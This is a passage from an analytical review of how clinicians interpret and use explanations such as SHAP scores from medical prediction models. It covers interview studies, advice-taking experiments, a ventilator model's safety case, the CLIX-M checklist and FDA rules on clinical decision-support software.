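Intensive-care staff in Australia asked for much the same. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports 45- to 60-minute interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses. Ten of the 14 preferred information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, to routine facts such as the length of stay. A senior nurse pointed out that everyone already knows long stays bring complications.

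A chart of past values would help clinicians assess the patient but, like the heart rate chart described earlier, could mislead them about the model. The heart-failure model was trained on individual laboratory results, so it can't detect a steep rise in NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A note beside the chart saying "the model uses only the latest value" would make this clear.

Normal ranges need similar care. On the sepsis screen, a normal range would show that the white cell count of 11.5 is high, directly below a heading for values that decrease the risk, so the clinician might think the software was broken. Showing the baseline group's typical value next to the normal range would help explain the apparent contradiction.

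Clinicians also have to distinguish between using an explanation to decide what to check and using it to decide what to treat. One cardiologist in the heart-failure study said he would use the SHAP scores when deciding on drug doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating a problem is fairly safe, because further tests can show whether the patient has it. But changing a dose based on a SHAP score assumes that the input causes the deterioration.

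### When two explanations disagree

The Australian study examined what clinicians do when explanation methods disagree. Participants saw a prototype of a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen listed the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, while the second method didn't list that vital sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

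The disagreement did not greatly concern the participants, provided the alerts were accurate. Twelve said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". One doctor remarked that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion.

This attitude is reasonable if the alert is meant to bring someone to the bedside. If one method lists blood pressure and the other breathing rate, a nurse will check both anyway. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, and clinicians on a ward don't know which alerts are correct. With a system like P-WIN, where few alerts preceded an event, staff need help deciding which alerts to take seriously, and conflicting lists of reasons would be harder to ignore. The attitude also doesn't suit someone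 reviewing a model before use, who needs to know which inputs it relies on.

The exercise can't show which method was more faithful. Rahman describes the explanations as varying in correctness and compares them with the vital sign that set off the alarm. But a model can predict a future alarm for low blood pressure from a fast heart rate. An explanation that lists only heart rate would then be faithful even though it doesn't match the alarm.

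### Few cues, grouped into patterns

Research on expertise helps explain why clinicians like short displays. In 2021, Jia, McDermid and colleagues proposed that clinicians review rankings of a model's inputs. Their 2023 paper, *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, draws on psychology to give a three-part account of what experts can use.

Experts base their judgements on few cues. In the cited studies, radiologists used two to six and pathologists used one to four. Experts differ from novices mainly in which information they select, so giving them more information doesn't necessarily help.

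Experts also group cues into familiar patterns, which psychologists call chunks. A doctor deciding whether to take a patient off a ventilator may ask whether the acid-base balance is right, a question that combines blood acidity, carbon dioxide and other values. Chunks let experts consider more information at once than they could item by item.

Finally, irrelevant information can weaken experts' judgement even when they know which information matters. This is the dilution effect.

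The account is plausible, but the two sets of figures come from studies published in 1968 and 1974, long before anyone read attributions from an electronic record. Jia and colleagues had not yet tested their recommendations with clinicians.

If they are right, the 25 attributions from their ventilator model are far too many for a bedside alert, and a list of P-WIN's 550 would be useless there. Shortening the list is an obvious fix, but it can distort the overall picture. Suppose the top four inputs each add 3 points to the predicted risk and the other 21 each subtract 0.5. The top four add 12 points and the others subtract 10.5, so the patient's predicted risk is only 1.5 points above the baseline. A clinician who saw only the top four would think the case for high risk was much stronger. Adding the line "all other inputs: −10.5" would correct this.

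Counterfactuals can also exceed the limit. To reverse the prediction in the ventilator example, the software changed nine of the 25 inputs at once, including the heart rate, the oxygen supply and the ventilator's mode. A clinician couldn't tell from this which of the nine changes mattered most.

Jia and colleagues propose dividing the 25 inputs into six groups, such as oxygenation and haemodynamics (heart rate and blood pressure), and suggest that developers could add up the scores in each group. This shortens the list, but experts chunk findings into meaningful patterns, and a sum doesn't show whether the model responds to those patterns. For example, a fast heart rate with low blood pressure suggests shock. A model could produce "haemodynamics +6" by responding to this combination or by adding 3 points for each abnormality separately, and a doctor who thinks in patterns would naturally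 assume the first. Grouping would work better if clinicians could open a group to see the inputs in it, which fits the paper's recommendation that explanations be interactive and offer several levels of detail.

The paper also acknowledges, as the earlier proposal did not, that clinicians can hardly tell from a ranking how the inputs affected the prediction.

### Approving what one expects

In several of these studies, clinicians judged an explanation partly by whether they would have given it themselves. Ten of the 15 cardiovascular professionals said the SHAP explanation agreed with their own reasoning. One had expected NT-proBNP to matter most and was pleased to find it at the top. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. A neonatal doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear from the published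 quotation which patient the doctor was discussing. If it was the first patient, the doctor preferred the list that omitted the vital sign behind the alarm.

Developers often count this kind of agreement in an explanation's favour. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items. An item on how well the rankings fit clinical experience received the highest average, 4.60. The paper rightly warns against treating ratings from such a small panel as evidence of clinical benefit. A larger panel would measure plausibility more precisely, but it still would not show whether the explanations were faithful.

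Agreement between an explanation and a clinician's view has some value, because a sound model should often rely on the same things as a good doctor. But clinicians are most likely to investigate when an explanation surprises them. Some of the Australian participants said that a plausible explanation that differed from their view would make them think again. If a clinician takes "heart rate +1" to mean a fall in heart rate, and that matches their view, they have no such reason to check.

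Experience may not protect against this. Experts recognize patterns from a few cues, so they may be especially quick to supply the missing fall. Junior staff know fewer patterns, but they are less able to notice an odd explanation, and participants in the Australian study thought that juniors would rely on explanations most.

In the Pavia study, clinicians who saw a model's predictions with explanations agreed with 86% of them, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted all 50 correct ones. The explanations may not have caused this, because the study had no group without them and the wrong cases were probably harder. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best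 decision.

None of these preference studies can show how often clinicians approve a false interpretation. In the heart-failure study, two cardiologists had checked the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews, so participants had little chance to react to an implausible one. A better experiment would use models whose rules the researchers know, such as Rules A and C. Clinicians would see the same patient and display for both models, then write down what they thought each model had reacted to and how confident they were. If they wrote "the fall in heart rate" with equal confidence for both, that confidence would have come from their own expectations, since the display was the same and only one model used the fall.

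## Do explanations lead clinicians to better decisions?

Explanations sometimes make clinicians follow a model's advice more closely, but experiments have seldom shown that adding an explanation to the advice makes clinicians' decisions more accurate. In the experiment closest to the proposal, doctors accepted more of the advice when a clinical interpretation accompanied the SHAP scores, which is an improvement only if the advice was right.

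### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure a model's influence with the weight of advice. A clinician makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a surgeon expects a patient to need 2 units of blood during an operation. The software recommends 6, and the surgeon orders 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, because the surgeon moved three-quarters of the way from the first estimate to the recommendation. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. A negative value means the clinician moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they overshot it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

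Whether 0.75 was a good response depends on how much blood the patient turns out to need:

| Units needed | Surgeon's error before the advice | Surgeon's error after the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 too few | 1 too few |
| 4 | 2 too few | 1 too many |
| 2 | None | 3 too many |

If w is the weight of advice, and an error counts as negative when the estimate is too low, then:

final error = (1 − w) × surgeon's first error + w × error in the advice

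An explanation that raises w therefore helps when the model is right and the surgeon is wrong, and does harm when the model is wrong and the surgeon is right. In the middle row, the best weight would have been 0.5, because the two errors would have cancelled out. A useful explanation would lead the surgeon to give good advice more weight and bad advice less. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both good and bad advice and the researchers know the right answers.

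### The blood-transfusion experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), the study's software predicts how many red blood cells a patient will need in chest surgery and uses SHAP to highlight the three inputs that contributed most.

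The clinicians made a decision about each written case, saw the software's output and decided again. The output came in three formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one format. These are the approximate averages:

| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
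| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The surgeon who first expected 2 units and received advice of 6 would order 4 units at a weight of 0.50 and about 5 at a weight of 0.73. So the change in format could affect an order by almost one unit of blood.

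The extra text did not seem to bother the clinicians, who rated the software as equally complex in all three formats and least inconsistent when it included the interpretation.

The influence of the format varied with seniority:

| Group | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
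| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

The senior doctors gave the bare result the least weight, but with the interpretation they followed the advice as closely as the residents did. For fellows, the differences could easily be due to chance. Each p-value is for a test of whether the three formats differ at all, so it doesn't show that the interpretation added something to SHAP within that group. Judging by how the group averages combine into the overall usability scores, residents probably made up about two-thirds of the sample, so the results for the other two groups come from few people.

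Usability, by contrast, improved mainly with SHAP for senior doctors, whose scores rose from 61 to 78 and then to 79 with the interpretation. Residents' scores rose from 59 to 64 with SHAP and to 70 with the interpretation. Trust rose at each step in every group.

Clinicians' trust sometimes rose without a clear rise in their acceptance of advice. Among clinicians from surgical departments, the trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as in the other large groups, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. In emergency departments, the weight of advice almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. Perhaps the surgeons had firmer views about how much blood an operation needs, but the experiment doesn't show this.

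The study's abstract doesn't say who wrote the interpretations, whether anyone checked them against the model, or whether any of the advice was wrong. It reports acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the clinicians' final decisions were better than their first ones.

These measures also don't show whether the interpretations were faithful to the model. A doctor might order more blood after reading that a low haemoglobin level makes a transfusion more likely, even if the model had barely used haemoglobin. The result is therefore evidence that clinicians find SHAP scores more persuasive with a medical interpretation, but it doesn't show that the interpretation resolved an ambiguity.

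The text format may also have been part of the appeal. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two explanation methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was that Occlusion-1 as text did better than SHAP as a chart. They concluded that format often matters more than content. The transfusion experiment added text and medical content at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

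A fourth format with a fluent but false interpretation would have helped show whether doctors' acceptance of the advice depended on the interpretation being true. An experiment with non-clinicians suggests that doctors might have accepted the advice just as often with a false interpretation. In that experiment, advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

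In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, an interview study of the same blood-ordering system, some participants said its effectiveness would depend on prescribers' skill with it and trust in it. One group stressed that the physician should make the final decision and remain responsible for the order. That safeguard depends on physicians recognizing wrong advice, which is harder when it comes with a persuasive argument.

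### Dating a pregnancy from an ultrasound image

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did measure accuracy. At the University of Oxford, the researchers asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. In the first stage they saw only the image, in the second they also saw a machine-learning model's estimate, and in the third they also saw an explanation of that estimate.

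The model compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images, and the display highlighted the matching regions. This explanation, which did not use SHAP or LIME, meant roughly "this looks like a 30-week fetus from the training images".

| | Average error (days) | Weight of advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image only | 23.5 | – |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 0.71 |
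| Model alone | 9.4 | – |

The model's estimate reduced the average error by almost eight days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues used a test for separate groups, although the same ten people took part in every stage. A paired test on the ten individual changes also gives a non-significant result (p-value about 0.35), with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a useful effect or a harmful one.

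The effect also varied widely between participants. With explanations, six became more accurate, three of them by about six or seven days. Four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days.

Two participants show how this could happen. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their trust and understanding. The other participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This person found that the explanations made them lose interest in the model's predictions, and they stopped revealing them. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so anyone the explanations persuaded to follow it would tend to improve, whether or not they understood how it worked.

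Nicolson and colleagues also asked whether participants relied on the model at the right times. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was less accurate. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, and the difference was again not significant. In the last stage, participants ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

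This definition improves on the weight of advice because it accounts for whether the sonographer or the model was more accurate. But it is based on the direction of the move, so it can count a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a sonographer says 190 and the model says 215. The model is less accurate, so moving towards it counts as over-reliance, even though a sonographer who moves from 190 to 195 halves their error.

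Participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Their trust did not change significantly. No participant characteristic known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but participants who later called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary clinical work because its participants had unusually good reasons to defer to the model. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring structures such as the head, and these participants had no training in judging gestational age by eye. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of the small improvement in the third stage.

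### Earlier experiments on following advice

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 28 healthcare workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Participants read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw the software's prediction, with or without an explanation, and estimated again. Each person assessed one patient with an explanation and one without.

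The median weight of advice was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. The software always predicted a heart attack, which the researchers treated as an estimate of 100%, so at a weight of 0.31 someone who first estimated 40% would have moved to about 59%. Because the prediction was also correct every time, the experiment could not have revealed whether the explanations made people too trusting.

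The explained advice influenced participants more, even though many were dissatisfied with the explanation. Their stated trust and their confidence did not differ significantly between the two formats. One doctor said the explanation put too much on the screen and slowed the decision.

Panigutti and colleagues also ignored minus signs when they calculated the weight of advice, so someone who moved from 50% to 40% after advice of 100% would score 0.2, the same as someone who moved from 50% to 60%. If some participants moved away from the advice, this would have made the advice look more influential than it was.

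Intensive-care doctors behaved differently in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, published in 2023. The 86 doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for simulated patients. Some cases came with no extra information, some with information about other doctors' prescriptions, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and an explanation. The table shows how far each addition shifted the doses from those in cases with no extra information:

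| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' prescriptions | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed the doses the doctors prescribed, but the explanation made little difference to the size of the change. The doctors took about the same time per case in all four conditions. Nicolson and colleagues also reported no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

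These two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the results. Most participants in the heart-attack study were nurses, and the prediction alone gave them little information. The intensive-care doctors had a median of 11 years of clinical experience, and a recommended dose is already specific enough for them to compare with their own. A change in dose shows only that the advice had an effect, and the new dose may not have been better for the patient.

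### Rejecting wrong advice

A main argument for explanations is that clinicians will notice a bad reason and reject the advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Some cases included a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The clinicians' choices were no more accurate with recommendations than without them, as judged by a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Later papers discussing the experiment report that explanations did not prevent clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations, and that explanations of incorrect predictions made their choices worse.

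Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 healthcare professionals to decide whether to admit each of ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19 to hospital, with help from a model called CORONET. For the first five patients, they saw CORONET's recommendation and score. For the other five, they also saw bars showing SHAP values and a chart comparing the patient with earlier patients.

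Each of the two sets of five patients included one whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. CORONET's recommendations are based only on the severity of COVID-19, and both patients needed admission because of complications of cancer treatment. These cases are a good test of clinical knowledge because their descriptions contained the information the model did not use.

Many participants followed the wrong advice. Fifteen of the 23 (65%) sent the first of these patients home without seeing an explanation, and 11 (48%) sent the second home after seeing one. The lower error rate for the second patient may not be due to the explanation, because the two patients differed and everyone saw them in the same order. When the advice was right, about 88% of decisions were correct.

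A display of SHAP values shows only the inputs the model used, so a clinician had to notice that something important was missing, such as the risk of infection after recent chemotherapy. When Wysocki and colleagues asked participants whether they understood when and why the model gave wrong recommendations, 57% reported the same understanding with explanations as without them, and 17% reported less.

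The explanations may also have encouraged quick agreement. Participants who agreed with the model took a median of 48 seconds without explanations and 38 seconds with them. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without explanations and 84 seconds with them, although this difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias but acknowledge that participants may have become faster with practice or lost interest. Practice would not explain why disagreement took longer with explanations. The extra time could be a good sign, since a clinician who disagrees with a model should perhaps think longer.

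In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues similarly reported that, with images, explanations did not offset a biased model's effect on clinicians' diagnoses.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, who ran the 2023 prescribing experiment, then studied whether doctors use explanations to catch dangerous advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), they put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. After choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor, the doctor saw a recommendation with four explanations on a large screen and could change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

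The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the recommendation was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the difference was not significant. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but there was no clear sign that the explanations had helped them do so. They still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and an explanation's rating didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it.

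Nagendran and colleagues point out that 19 doctors were too few to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations. A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the doctors could not have used a change in the explanations to tell the two apart. The result doesn't show what would happen if a faithful explanation contained an obvious warning, for example if it showed that the model recommended a large dose because a priest had visited.

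*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports another simulation of intensive care, in which doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI system's recommendation. Their first prescriptions had varied widely even though the doctors had the same information. Doctors whose first doses were further from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe recommendations.

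Clinicians can also reject wrong advice without using explanations. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports an experiment in which UK clinicians decided whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They often disregarded the software's incorrect recommendations but rarely used the available explanations. Most of their decisions were similar with and without the software.

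Some evidence favours explanations. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study that gave radiologists accurate and inaccurate systems, each with and without explanations. Explanations reduced the false lessons radiologists picked up from the inaccurate system and helped them learn more from the accurate one. But Digital Health Insights reports on a skin-lesion study with primary care doctors and laypeople, in which adding explanations to an AI prediction could do more harm than good in some situations. The explanations included text from a language model and pictures of similar skin conditions.

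### The evidence as a whole

Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians and other users evaluated explanations from medical decision-support systems. They included only papers published after 2017 in leading journals or conferences. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30. Twelve studies used SHAP, the most common explanation method.

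Twenty studies reported a positive attitude among participants, 11 reported a neutral one and none reported a negative one. A positive attitude doesn't show that decisions improved. In many of the studies, the researchers were evaluating a tool they had built, which may have made a negative report less likely.

The survey sometimes treats a favourable attitude as an improvement in decisions. It lists the blood-transfusion experiment under "Improvements in Risk Assessments", although the experiment's abstract reports acceptance, not accuracy. The same heading includes the largest of the 31 studies, in which 116 clinicians diagnosed melanoma. Explanations increased their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

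Other studies in the survey also found that clinicians' attitudes may not match their performance. In a cardiology study, LIME explanations raised clinicians' confidence but did not change their decisions. In a neurology study, clinicians considered decision trees the most explainable format, but those who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse.

One of the more encouraging results comes from a system that estimates the risk of complications after surgery and lists the three inputs that contributed most. Physicians became better at identifying which patients were at risk, with a net improvement of 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. But the study compared this with their judgement before they saw the system, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions, not the explanations. In the Oxford study, most of the gain in accuracy appeared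 before participants saw any explanations.

Clinicians may also use a recommendation in ways that a single average doesn't capture. The survey describes 24 intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while using a sepsis treatment system with SHAP explanations. Some ignored its recommendations, some relied on them, some considered them as additional evidence, and some negotiated, accepting one part of a recommendation and not another. A clinician who accepts the recommended fluid but rejects the drug has a weight of advice of 1 for the fluid and 0 for the drug. The average of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the clinician half-accepted both.

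The survey describes no study that measured what happened to patients afterwards. The decision experiments described here didn't measure this either, because they used written cases, stored records and images, or simulated patients. In real care, doctors might catch more wrong advice because they can examine a patient repeatedly and ask colleagues before they act on an alert. But they might also be too busy to look at the explanation. The report on the antibiotic study says that prospective clinical trials are needed to find out what such software does in practice.

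Researchers can sometimes get better outcome measures without a clinical trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure how the format of explanations written by language models affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Researchers could also measure the accuracy of transfusion decisions by using past operations for which they know how much blood each patient needed.

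### Whether anyone has tested an ambiguous trend

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they know a model responded to a trend rather than a level. The survey doesn't describe any of its 31 studies as testing this either.

The model in the heart-attack experiment used a sequence of hospital visits. The display showed each diagnosis as a dot under the visit where it occurred, and coloured the dots for diagnoses that had influenced the prediction. Participants could see which diagnoses mattered, but not whether the model responded to their order or only to their presence. Some participants asked to see the time between visits. Since every prediction was correct, participants who misunderstood the role of time would have looked just as successful as those who understood it.

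Gambetti and colleagues also describe a system that predicts delayed loss of blood supply to the brain after a bleed. It displayed static and changing contributors to the risk, and the team that built it studied it with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers in the study cared most about how the model worked, while the clinicians wanted its output to make clinical sense. When a trend is ambiguous, this preference could lead clinicians to accept the more plausible interpretation without checking it.

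A direct test could use the earlier patient whose heart rate fell from 110 to 70 after a beta-blocker. Clinicians would see the same "heart rate +1" with one of two interpretations: "the model is reacting to the fall" or "the model is reacting to the low value". Six hours later, the heart rate would still be 70 and the alert would still be on, as under the earlier Rule C (an alert at 75 or below). The researchers would record whether clinicians ordered unnecessary tests. If those given the true interpretation ordered fewer than those given the false one, knowing what the model had responded to improved their decisions. A third group given no interpretation would show whether a false one is worse than none.

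## Who should interpret the attributions, and when?

A panel of clinicians and developers is best placed to interpret a model's attributions, before a hospital starts using the model, because the panel has the time and access to test its interpretation. A bedside clinician knows the patient best but usually can't test the model. A language model can turn the scores into readable text in seconds, but it normally has no information about the prediction model beyond the scores.

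| | Panel before deployment | Clinician at the bedside | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Weeks or months | Minutes | Seconds |
| Information | Many patients' records and the model itself | One patient, including facts missing from the record | The scores and the record |
| Ability to test an interpretation | Good | Very limited | None, unless it can run the prediction model |
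| Who answers for a mistake | Developer and hospital | Often the clinician | Unsettled |

### The York ventilator study

Jia and colleagues, at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary, give an example of how a model can be reviewed before deployment. Their model predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. A patient who comes off too early may urgently need the breathing tube again, and one who stays on too long risks pneumonia. The researchers therefore set a single safety requirement, that the model must predict at the right time that a patient is ready.

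The researchers used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database and 25 inputs to predict whether a patient would be ready in the next hour. A convolutional neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They chose the network for its accuracy, although they then needed separate methods to explain its predictions.

The researchers used one such method during training to decide whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient for whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them was right. They then estimated how much each training patient had contributed to the other network's error. Three of the 15 who contributed most had needed the tube again, so the researchers excluded this group. The decision is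 sensible, since staff had probably removed some of these tubes too early, but a test patient for whom the network trained with these patients was right might have led the researchers to include them.

For the clinical review, the researchers computed attributions with DeepLIFT and averaged them over the whole dataset. The top five inputs were the patient's sedation level, the oxygen concentration of the supplied air, the ventilator's mode, and two airway pressures. Age, sex and ethnicity scored close to zero. The researchers compared the ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and consulted clinicians. They concluded that the model had learned a valid clinical association.

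The baseline makes this ranking harder to interpret. It was an artificial patient with the lowest value of every input in the dataset, so it combined the deepest sedation, the slowest heart rate and the lowest blood pressure. Sedation may have ranked first partly because most patients were far more alert than the baseline. Age scored low even though most patients were also much older than the baseline, so that result is more convincing.

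The ventilator's mode is ambiguous in another way. Staff choose the mode, and when they already think the patient is nearly ready, they may switch to one that lets the patient do more of the breathing. The model's prediction could reflect the patient's breathing or the staff's preparations. A clinician would expect this input to rank near the top in either case.

The study's counterfactuals give some reason to suspect the second explanation. For one 78-year-old woman, the network's output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. Software produced three altered records that reversed the prediction, with five, nine and five changes. All three changed the ventilator's mode, lowered the same airway pressure and added a successful breathing trial, which staff normally attempt only when they are considering removing the tube. Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five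 changes as a sign that the prediction is robust, though they accept that one patient is not enough. They don't report whether the three shared changes alone would have reversed the prediction, which a panel could check by running the model once more.

### The attributions in the safety argument

Jia and colleagues present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The top claim, that the model meets the safety requirement, rests on four others about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and the checks on the finished model. The attributions appear several levels further down, under the claim that the model has learned a valid clinical association. That claim depends on two smaller ones, that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice and that clinical evidence supports the ranking.

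Neither of these smaller claims covers whether the clinicians interpreted the ranking correctly. The argument needs a third claim, that tests on the model confirm their interpretation. For the ventilator's mode, a test could compare the model's outputs before and after changing only the mode.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in such an argument but can't assure safety by themselves. They didn't develop the claims about the data and the correctness of the software, and they warn that their evidence doesn't justify using the model on patients, which will often require clinical trials. They also recommend generating new explanations whenever developers update a model, so a panel's approval applies to only one version.

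### A checklist for the panel

The York researchers describe the clinicians' part only as consultation. A panel could make its review more systematic with the 14-item checklist, called CLIX-M, that Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics*, drew up from interviews with clinicians and earlier research:

| Category | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the explanations are for |
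| Clinical attributes | Relevance, coherence, actionability |
| Decision attributes | Correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness, causal validity |
| Model attributes | Links to the patient's course, bias and fairness, troubleshooting, overall findings, limitations |

Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales, such as "very incoherent" to "very coherent". Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts and advise against adding the three ratings together, because each measures something different. Data scientists assess most of the other attributes. To assess confidence, for example, they can recompute the attributions on random subsets of patients, or retrain the model several times, and see how much the ranking changes.

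The checklist would catch several of the problems described earlier, including attributions that change with the method or the random sample. It would probably not catch the ambiguity between trend and level. A panel reviewing "heart rate +1" would call it relevant and coherent, and the score might stay the same in every rerun. The correctness item doesn't help much either, because it compares explanations with a known right answer where one exists, such as the diseased region of an image, and so measures whether the model used what it should have. The checklist has no item in which clinicians write down what they think a score means and then test it.

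*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood glucose prediction in diabetes, shows how people can conclude too much from a clinical review. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers looked for published support for its cut-offs, such as a temperature of 36°C. They reported that these checks confirmed the patterns were mechanistic and not coincidental, and that the model met the checklist's requirement for plausibility. But when staff follow a protocol, the records reflect it, so a model can agree with the protocol without having learned anything about the disease.

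Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to revise it with a wider group of experts. They advise clinicians to use explanations only to supplement their own judgement. They also warn that explanations without causal support can't guide the choice of treatment.

### What US regulators assume about the bedside

US law already distinguishes between decisions that leave time for a review and those that don't. Since December 2016, decision-support software has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the slides for the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) list:

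1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In its guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, citing a single conference paper from 2004.

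Whether the FDA regulates prediction software can depend on how soon the predicted event would happen, even when the inputs are the same. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours.

In an FDA example very close to the invented heart rate alert, software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration is a device. It fails the fourth criterion, and it also fails the first because the FDA counts a series of repeated measurements as a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate clinical visits generally don't count as a pattern. A system that analyses hourly heart rates would be a device whether it had learned Rule A (a fall of at least 30) or Rule C (a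 current rate of at most 75).

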